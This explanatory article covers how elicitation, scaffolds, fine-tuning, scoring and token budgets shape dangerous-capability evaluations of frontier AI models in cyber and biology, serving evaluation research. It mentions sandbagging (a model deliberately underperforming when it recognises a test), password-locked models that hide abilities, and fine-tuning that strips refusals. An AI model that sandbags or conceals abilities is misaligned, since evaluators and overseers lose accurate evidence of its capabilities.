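# How dangerous-capability evaluation results depend on elicitation, scoring and aggregation choices

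## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and which choices shape its result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These harms mainly involve cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research that outruns human supervision. Developers of the most advanced AI models use these tests to apply their own safety policies. A typical policy sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. The developer then tests each new model to see whether it reaches the threshold.

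Such policies are now standard among the large developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm of this industry association has published one that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Developers test their own AI models, often alongside outside specialists who bring their own methods, and at least one government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models from several companies. They follow no common procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) attributes the differences partly to resources, expected capabilities, and the setting in which the developer plans to release the model.

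The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an example from cybersecurity. The institute built a simulated corporate network and had Anthropic's AI model try to take it over, which required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the chain in 3 of 10 attempts.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes experts working through biological weapons scenarios stage by stage. They tried to extract information from the model that would help a given attacker more than the web does, and found little beyond time savings.

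For AI research, the same company used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. Gemini 3 Pro made sixteen two-hour attempts at each of five tasks. The evaluators counted the best attempt on four tasks. They averaged the attempts on the fifth because the model cannot see its scores on that task and so could not have picked its best attempt. The combined score was well below the level that would have triggered an alert.

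### One evaluation from start to finish

Google's cyber evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, shows how many decisions lie between a worry about harm and a published result.

Google began its evaluation by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the evaluators estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. An AI model reaches the resulting threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what the attacker already had. The evaluators chose which attacks and attackers to consider, and because the definition contains no number, they also had to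 decide what kind of test result would satisfy it.

The next step was to design a proxy task, because an AI model cannot be tested on real victims. The evaluators identified four skills that such attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. With an outside partner, they wrote 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. They concentrated on the 12 hardest. A newer set of 13 challenges combines several stages into a complete attack. At this step, evaluators choose the tasks, their difficulty and their realism.

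The next step, running the attempts, involved elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to draw out an AI model's best performance. Gemini 3 Pro worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives an AI model tools and runs it in a loop. This scaffold prompted the model to review its observations and its plan before each action, let it run commands and Python scripts and search the web, and allowed up to five retries when it produced a malformed instruction. Other evaluators might have chosen a different prompt, a larger token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt), or extra training on similar tasks.

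Scoring can require judgment here, even though the AI model either captures the flag or does not. On two challenges, Gemini 3 Pro reached the flag by a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have succeeded the intended way, and counted both challenges as solved. A stricter scoring rule would have counted them as unsolved.

Google gave the AI model 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Each solved challenge counted equally toward the total. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges, compared with 6 of 12 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

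The last step was to compare the results with the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 took it past an "alert threshold", a lower level that serves as an early warning. But it solved none of the 13 complete attacks, and the experts concluded that it had not reached the main threshold. That conclusion relied heavily on this newer set, for which the company had only preliminary results. The company also chooses where to set the thresholds. In biology, an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold under the previous version of the policy. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised version, which the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm.

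These findings describe an AI model that is almost a year old. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers its latest successor. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this time Google could not rule out, based on its assessment, that the model had reached several thresholds.

### The result as a function

With the tasks held fixed, the result of an evaluation can be written as

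R(M; E, S, A)

where M is the AI model, E the elicitation, S the scoring rule, and A the aggregation, meaning the way the evaluator combines scores over attempts, tasks or tests. One complete choice of E, S and A is a specification. People usually quote R as though it depended on M alone. The institute's network attack shows otherwise, since the same ten attempts yield 30% if only a complete takeover counts and 69% if every completed step earns credit.

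Any value of R has two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling error comes from the limited number of tasks and attempts under one fixed specification. Specification sensitivity is how far R moves when one defensible specification replaces another. Suppose an AI model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts with a basic scaffold and in 50% with a better one. The standard error of a success rate p after k independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/k). With ten attempts per scaffold, the standard errors are about 14 and 16 percentage points, so sampling error could easily hide the difference. With 1,000 attempts per scaffold, they fall to about 1.4 and 1.6 points, which makes the 20-point gap easy to detect but does not reduce it.

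Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, give the reason in general form. They write an AI model's score on a test item as

score = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here θ is the underlying capability on that item and ε is random error with an average of zero. The middle terms are systematic shifts: s depends on how the evaluator phrases the item, r on settings such as the randomness of the AI model's output, and g on context such as standing instructions. Averaging over many attempts brings ε close to zero but doesn't reduce the shifts, because they are the same in every attempt. The equation covers only elicitation, and scoring and aggregation involve further choices.

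Published error bars usually describe the uncertainty that comes from sampling tasks and runs. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a time horizon for each AI model, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is 16 minutes at 80% success. To produce the error bands, the institute resamples its tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and plots the spread of the resulting estimates. It keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it can compare AI models over time. The institute says that this setup understates what the models can do, and that without the cap success rates become too high to calculate any time horizon. The error bands don't include the effect of the cap or the scaffold. More attempts also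 wouldn't make up for a shortage of tasks, and the longest estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

The number of attempts can affect what an evaluation measures. Extra attempts make an estimated success rate more precise, but they change the quantity being measured if a challenge counts as solved after one success. An AI model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 78% chance in 75. Google used between 10 and 30 attempts for two Gemini 2.0 models, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, which also had more steps per attempt and additional tools. Google warns that the results are not strictly comparable across generations. The rise from 6 to 11 solved challenges therefore reflects changes in both the models and how they were tested, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the published figures.

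### Why success and failure carry different weight

A success shows that an AI model can do at least what it did in the test. If it takes over a test network, no better prompt or larger budget could make that finding false. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capability. The success has to be genuine, which is why Google's experts read the transcripts of the two shortcuts. It also establishes the capability only under test conditions, which may differ from those in the real world. The AI Security Institute notes that its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems.

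A failure is harder to interpret, because the AI model may lack the capability or may have failed for another reason: the token budget ran out, a tool broke, the prompt was poor, or safety training made the model refuse. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, built to test attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the institute did not conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. An AI model might also underperform on purpose because it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google checked for sandbagging and found none, although Gemini 3 Pro wrote in some transcripts that its environment looked artificial.

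Evaluators should look for such faults, but they cannot show that they have found them all. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached an AI model's best performance. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which failed at most tasks of one hacking type until another team changed the scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score obtained and the score that better elicitation would have obtained, and evaluators cannot infer its size from a failed attempt.

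An evaluation result can be used to argue that an AI model has reached a capability threshold or that it has not. A valid demonstration of the capability largely establishes the first claim, provided the task is a fair proxy for the threat. An ordinary release depends on the second claim. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, an AI model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. To support this claim, an evaluator needs to show that the model failed the tasks and to argue that it would still have failed with better elicitation.

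Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, that argument is possible for misuse by people. The evaluator has to elicit more than any attacker could, but not everything the AI model can do. Fine-tuning the AI model or testing a version without safety training can give the evaluator that advantage, but an attacker who steals the AI model gains it too. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable limit on what the evaluator must elicit when an AI model acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

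Developers do not always explain how their elicitation compares with the effort that attackers would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on this point because its policy listed elicitation techniques without relating them to attackers' effort.

A developer can also report that the evidence supports neither claim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. One way a model can reach that threshold is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its controls based on preliminary results, without waiting for a demonstration.

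### What a score estimates

Both claims treat a score as evidence of capability, which requires assuming how the two are related. Jo and Wilson call such an assumption a theory of capability and take five from the study of human testing. Most AI evaluations implicitly adopt classical test theory, which equates capability with the average score and treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory treats success on a harder item as stronger evidence of capability. It assumes that a test-taker with hidden ability θ succeeds on item i with probability σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability.

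Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of separate skills. They allow for a "slip", when a test-taker has the skills but fails, and a "guess", when a test-taker succeeds without them. Bayesian network models add dependencies between skills, and response-time models account for effort as well as correctness.

Jo and Wilson tested whether the choice of theory matters by giving seven small open AI models eight language and reasoning tasks and analysing the same answers under four of the theories. Rankings under the first two theories mostly agreed. However, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Under one of the two skill-based theories, poor film recommendations indicated a lack of social reasoning, but under the other they could instead indicate a lack of world knowledge. The tasks were harmless,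 so the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of theory would change a dangerous-capability result.

In the cyber evaluations, the scores of 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 do not contradict each other, because they estimate different things. The 11 of 12 score is close to the kind used in classical test theory. A time horizon, which accounts for how long each task takes a person, is closer to item response theory. Each of Google's 13 complete attacks requires every skill in the chain, so an AI model could have most of the skills and still complete none of the attacks.

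Jo and Wilson argue that a simple average of benchmark results carries assumptions even when it tracks what developers care about, and that these assumptions cause trouble once people use the score for something else. This is their reply to the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools and need nothing more than such an average. Dangerous-capability scores are always used for something else, since their purpose is to support a decision about safeguards. The theories also limit what specification sensitivity can mean. When results from two prompts are scored and averaged the same way, the difference between them can be given in percentage points. A success rate of 70% and a time horizon of 16 minutes are in different units, so the only way to compare them is to ask whether each supports the same claim about the threshold.

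## How much do prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning change the score?

Scoring and aggregation use only the record of an AI model's attempts, so they cannot recover an ability that elicitation failed to bring out. Evaluators improve elicitation mainly by changing the prompt, changing the scaffold, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected material. Each method has changed scores by tens of percentage points in published tests. Most of the controlled evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks unrelated to severe harm. Only a few studies measure the effect on dangerous capabilities.

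The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

### Prompts

AI models often change their answers when an evaluator changes the prompt without changing the task, for example by labelling the answers 1 to 4 instead of A to D, reordering them, or rewording an instruction. Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting alone could cause large differences in accuracy, as Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) recount in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. Sclar's team recommended that evaluators report results for several plausible formats instead of one.

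Kamal and colleagues took questions from six datasets and gave them to AI models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) in many versions. They reworded instructions, substituted synonyms, added spelling mistakes, changed the layout, replaced the answer labels, or reordered the answers. They also set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so that any change would come mainly from the prompt. For each question i and each type of change, they calculated a consistency score:

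Cᵢ = max nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ

Here nᵢ(y) is the number of versions that produced answer y, and Nᵢ is the total number of versions. If eight of ten versions produce answer B, consistency is 0.8.

Average consistency was 0.849 on objective questions, which have a fixed right answer, and 0.787 on questions about opinions and values. Synonyms had little effect, with consistency at 0.938 for objective questions and 0.933 for opinion questions. Layout changes had more effect, especially on opinion questions (0.873 and 0.743). Reordering the answers had by far the largest effect (0.485 and 0.328).

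The figure of 0.485 warrants some caution. An AI model cannot give the right answer to a question more often than it gives its most common answer, so average accuracy cannot exceed average consistency. The figure would mean the models answered fewer than half of the reordered objective questions correctly, which is low for well-known exam benchmarks. The figure also depends on matching each reordered letter to the option it stood for. An error in that step would make a model look inconsistent even if it always chose the same option.

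These results concern consistency, not accuracy, and none of the questions tested a dangerous capability. An AI model that switches from one wrong answer to another becomes less consistent, but its score stays the same. Answer order could also matter in some biology tests, which use multiple-choice questions, but not in hacking challenges, which have no answers to reorder. The contrast between objective and opinion questions also suggests that evaluators can't assume prompt sensitivity measured on one kind of task applies to another.

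There is direct, though old, evidence from cybersecurity that prompts can change the score. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested AI models on buffer-overflow challenges. In these, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its input, and the solver must exploit this flaw to make the program print a score that it would not normally print. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 out of 1 with 20 attempts at each challenge and the original instructions, which did not mention a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to obtain the full score, its result rose to as much as 0.72.

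That sentence stated the goal and also revealed that the program contained a flaw. A real attacker would state the goal but would not usually know in advance that a particular program was vulnerable. The higher score is therefore a better estimate of whether the AI model could exploit a known kind of flaw than of whether it could find a target by itself. Evaluators who improve a prompt need to separate clearer instructions from hints that the attacker in their threat scenario would not have.

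### Scaffolds

The same cyber challenges show how a scaffold can raise a score. They came from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in 2024. In its original form, an AI model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input to the program, without writing out any reasoning or testing its answer. The models scored badly, and the benchmark's creators concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their current state.

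Glazunov and Brand thought these conditions were unrealistic because human security researchers form a hypothesis, test it and try again. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt, and the scaffold automatically checked whether the final answer worked.

Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original test with more attempts, which helps separate the scaffold's effect from the effect of repetition. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on the buffer-overflow challenges with one attempt under the original conditions, and 0.20 with 20 attempts. With the Naptime scaffold, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. More attempts alone would probably not have raised the original score to that level. All the successes under the original conditions were partial solutions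 worth half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected that score to level off at around 0.50.

The scaffold did not help every AI model. Given 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it. On another set of challenges, in which the solver has to crash a program, Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score fell from 0.28 to 0.26 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand explain that an AI model benefits from the tools only if it requests the code, writes a working script, runs the program and reports the result, and that smaller models struggle to do all of this reliably in one attempt.

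These AI models are more than two years old, so the size of the improvement says little about current ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison with newer AI models, although not on dangerous capabilities. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting the data, and compared three scaffolds:

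- ReAct is a single loop in which the AI model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work into three roles. A planner breaks down the task, an actor carries out the steps, and a rater checks the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-then-Executor has the AI model write a complete plan without any tools, and then passes the plan to a fresh prompt that carries it out.

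Five AI models answered 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next level, attempting each question three times in each scaffold. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| AI model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, without faulty runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without faulty runs |
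|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 (16–36) | 25 (17–36) | 20 (12–29) | 26 (17–36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 (1–18) | 13 (6–24) | 10 (2–20) | 22 (13–33) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 (4–23) | 3 (1–10) | 14 (7–22) | 28 (21–36) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 (1–16) | 6 (1–16) | 17 (10–24) | 17 (10–24) |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 (1–12) | 4 (1–12) | 6 (2–13) | 6 (2–13) |

The faulty runs were 314 attempts that ended early after Anthropic's interface returned an unexpected error code. All involved Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. If they count as failures, ReAct is the best scaffold for Opus at Level 1, with 83% accuracy, and Planner-then-Executor is the worst, with 70%. Without them, Planner-then-Executor comes first with 84%, and the three scaffolds are within 3 points of each other. At Level 2, removing the faulty runs widens Opus's gap between scaffolds from 14 to 28 points.

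Starace treats the results without these runs as the corrected ones, but those results may overstate how well the planning scaffolds performed. The fault arose after the software trimmed earlier web addresses from the AI model's working text. Trimming is most likely in long runs, which often come from hard questions. Removing the faulty runs could therefore have left the planning scaffolds with easier questions than ReAct. The true gap for Opus at Level 2 is probably between 14 and 28 points.

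The smallest gaps in the table may not reflect any scaffold effect. The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so its interval excludes zero even when all three scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the interval for the difference between each pair of scaffolds includes zero. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests that three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points by chance, compared with the 6 points Starace observed.

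ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gaps between ReAct and the others reflect both the tools and the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools but still produced different results. With all runs included, Haiku scored 20 points higher at Level 2 in Planner-Actor-Rater than in Planner-then-Executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. An evaluator who gives every AI model the same scaffold to be fair may therefore elicit one model's abilities much better than another's.

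Starace had predicted that more capable AI models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this was true of Anthropic's models at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points with no such trend. This may be because strong models have little room to improve on easy questions. Dangerous-capability tests are usually hard, so the Level 2 results are probably the better guide to them. However, all five models ran without extended reasoning, and a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help more under that restriction.

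Starace also cites several related results. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a coding benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and found that model rankings stayed stable, although absolute scores became harder to predict. Stable rankings are of limited use for a capability threshold, which is an absolute standard. By contrast, Gringras (2026) found that scaffolds had little effect on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same.

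Training can also make an AI model's score depend on a particular scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested open AI models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in four scaffolds. Developers had fine-tuned two of these models on records of work done in one of the scaffolds, OpenHands. One solved 49.7% of the problems in OpenHands but 20.4% in a minimal scaffold. The other fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode could not read.

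Before this fine-tuning, the second AI model had solved 18.4% of the problems in OpenCode. An evaluator who used only OpenCode would have concluded that the training had made the model worse at programming, although its score in OpenHands had risen from 29.0% to 52.6%. An outside evaluator with a standard scaffold could make a similar mistake in a dangerous-capability test if the developer had trained the model to work in a different scaffold.

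Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the score differences between scaffolds, since the base versions' scores vary less. They do vary less in percentage points, but not always in proportion. One base version scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 8.0% in the minimal scaffold, a larger relative drop than the fine-tuned version's, from 49.7% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning may have increased a sensitivity to scaffolds that the base version already had.

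A scaffold can also affect how long an AI model keeps working. On an open-ended task, the model may submit an answer long before it runs out of tokens. The scaffold can save that answer and start a fresh copy of the model with a summary of the work so far. This differs from raising the token budget because the model had left tokens unused.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning changes the AI model itself. It can teach new skills or remove the effects of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal scores zero, just like a wrong answer, even when the model has the relevant knowledge. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to comply with every request.

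Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used fine-tuning for both purposes before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Testing only the released version would have shown what it did for an ordinary user, but not what a capable attacker could turn it into.

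The researchers first rewarded the model during training for complying with harmful requests. They report that this can bring the refusal rate close to zero while preserving performance on general benchmarks. They then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology by training it to use a web browser while it reasoned and giving it public and internal biology datasets. They also created laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find, because early tests showed that it was furthest behind human experts at this skill.

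The effect was largest on Gryphon Free Response, a set of written questions. The released version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. The researchers attribute the improvements in biology partly to removing refusals and partly to greater ability. Of their four main biology tests, only this one triggered many refusals, because the others mostly use harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Refusals would be harder to notice if an AI model answered most questions and refused only the few that mattered most than if they reduced its score to zero.

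The fine-tuned AI model still performed worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the training targeted that skill. It beat OpenAI's o3, an earlier model, by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

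This is stronger evidence of a limit than an ordinary failed test, because the researchers identified a weakness and trained the AI model to overcome it. They considered an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The result covers the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and a group with better data or later methods might have achieved more.

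Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate how much its release would add to existing risks. They did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Correcting this bias would probably strengthen their conclusion that the release added little risk. The reverse imbalance, with light elicitation of the new model and heavy elicitation of the old ones, would be a serious flaw because it would understate the added risk.

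Whether to test an AI model with or without refusals depends on the threat. An attacker who can obtain the weights can remove the refusals, so the relevant version is the helpful-only one, which doesn't refuse. If attackers can reach the model only through a company's service, its safeguards also matter, and so does how easily someone could bypass them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and report any attempts to bypass the safeguards and how well these worked.

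Evaluators can test an elicitation method on an AI model with a known hidden ability. They train the model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to restore its performance without the password. Because they know how well the model does with the password, they can measure how much of the ability the method recovers, which they can't do with an ordinary model. Success on this test does not guarantee success on ordinary models, because a deliberately hidden ability may respond to elicitation differently from one that nobody has yet drawn out.

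### Deciding which failures to fix

One way to interpret failed attempts is to sort them by how easily more elicitation would fix them.

Some failures have a simple cause and a fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals, crashed tools, prompts cut short by the software, and commands in the wrong format. These failures are weak evidence about the AI model's ability, so evaluators should fix the problem and repeat the attempt, or count the attempt as a success. The 8.4% score in OpenCode reflects this kind of failure, because a program that translated between the two command formats might have raised it considerably.

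Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the AI model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in a long task. Evaluators should try to improve the model's performance on practice tasks, then accept any such failures that remain in the final test. For example, gpt-oss still missed errors in laboratory protocols after the researchers had made a serious attempt to correct this weakness through training.

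A change that helps with one task can also cause problems with another. For instance, telling an AI model to check every step prevents careless mistakes, but the model may then run out of tokens on long tasks. Evaluators can look for a reasonable compromise on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain, or they can be more cautious and treat these failures as easy to fix. There was a similar trade-off between AI models on GAIA, where the planning scaffold that suited Haiku did not suit Gemini.

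If an evaluator fixes the problem that caused a failure and the AI model succeeds on a repeat attempt, the result demonstrates the capability. Changing the failure to a success without a repeat attempt only predicts what the model would have done, so the score is no longer a secure lower bound. Such a prediction can still be useful to a developer who wants to avoid underestimating the danger, provided that the report also gives the observed score.

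Sorting the failures also requires judgment, and an evaluator who wanted a low score could describe an easily fixed failure as a real limitation. Outside reviewers can check for this if the evaluator provides a transcript and an explanation for each failed attempt.

The AI Security Institute uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They check that information from the test has not leaked into the material used for elicitation. They also look for glaring failures, make sure the model has appropriate tools, and try prompting techniques that might help. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which keeps colleagues from repeating the failed ones and shows how much effort went into the final score.

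The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between AI models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms. The checklist can therefore make elicitation more careful and easier to compare, but evaluators cannot use it to decide when to stop. The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford.

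### Can elicitation overfit to the test?

Heavy elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose an AI model succeeds in half of all attempts, whatever the prompt. An evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, once each on the same 50 tasks, and reports the best result. By chance alone, the best prompt will score about 61% on average, without revealing any additional ability. This is overfitting. The chosen elicitation does well because it fits those particular tasks or because some attempts were lucky, and its advantage disappears on other tasks or in new attempts.

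Evaluators can detect this by keeping some tasks out of the elicitation process. On 50 new tasks, the winning prompt in the example would again score about 50% on average, which would show that the improvement was not real. NAAIMES calls failing to separate these tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for initial exploration, about 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. These percentages are a starting point, because the number of tasks in each set matters more than its share of the total.

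The guidance covers automatically graded tests and leaves most agent-specific issues, such as scaffold design, to other documents. Wallace and colleagues divided their tasks in a similar way for cyber tests in which the AI model worked as an agent. They trained the model on school-level and university-level hacking challenges and some with no assigned level, and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation, so any improvement on those would have to come from skills that carried over to new and harder problems.

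Their biology tests were also distinct from the training data, but may have resembled it more closely. One training dataset came from work with Gryphon Scientific, and one test is named after that company. Some of the improvement on that test could therefore reflect familiarity with its style of question.

Held-out tasks are less helpful when an evaluation has few tasks. If Google had reserved 20–30% of its 13 complete cyberattacks for a final test, that test would have contained only three or four. Even with 12 held-out tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily miss a 20-point drop caused by overfitting. Evaluators can write more tasks, but realistic dangerous-capability tasks take expert time to create. Evaluators can also try fewer prompts and scaffolds, which reduces overfitting but increases the risk of missing a real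 ability.

Held-out tasks can reveal overfitting to the tasks, but not dependence on the scaffold. The AI model that scored 52.6% in OpenHands was trained on software problems that excluded those in SWE-bench Verified, but its score still depended heavily on the scaffold. Testing it on more held-out problems in OpenHands would not have revealed this. An evaluator has to change the scaffold as well as the tasks to detect it.

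Tuning to a particular task can be realistic. An attacker who wants to break into one network can adjust prompts and tools to that network and learn from each failed attempt. The attacker would have access to error messages from the target, but not to a solution written by the test's designers. If the evaluator used only feedback that the attacker could also get, the tuned score may be a fair estimate of what the AI model could do to that network, even if the model would do much worse against another.

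## How much does the allowed computation change the score?

An AI model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Evaluators usually stop an attempt when the model reaches a token limit. Some limit the number of steps, the time or the cost instead, which has much the same effect. A model that would have solved a task after 12 million tokens scores zero if the limit is 10 million, the same as a model that could never have solved it.

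A larger budget helps only if the AI model can keep working productively. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, often a few hundred thousand tokens. For longer attempts, the scaffold has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary, a technique called context compaction. Until recently, extra tokens still made little difference in cyber tests, because models lost track of long tasks and did not recover from mistakes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular report that this changed around November 2025. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

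### Success curves

Evaluators can show the effect of the budget with a cumulative success curve, which gives the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve for a single attempt i as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is the attempt's best score, κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first achieved that score, and t is the budget. The curve for a benchmark is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in three of them, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens. Its success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

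If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the AI model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. If a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers say that a curve has levelled off when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

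On a set of 71 hacking challenges with five attempts each, two late successes among the 355 attempts are enough to raise a model's g above 1. The size of g is therefore more informative than whether it exceeds 1.

The curve may also understate what an AI model can do with a small budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points out that a score read partway through a long run matches the score from a separate short run only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model told it has 1 million tokens might use a quicker approach than one told it has 50 million. METR says the size of this effect in practice is unclear. If it is large, success curves exaggerate the benefit of bigger budgets.

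### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They used one simple scaffold throughout and gave each model five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. After every submission, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer in the other. The model could submit up to 999 answers in an attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

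The researchers also reused results from two of the AI Security Institute's cyber benchmarks, one covering 10 AI models and the other 5. Both again used five attempts per task, and only with feedback on success.

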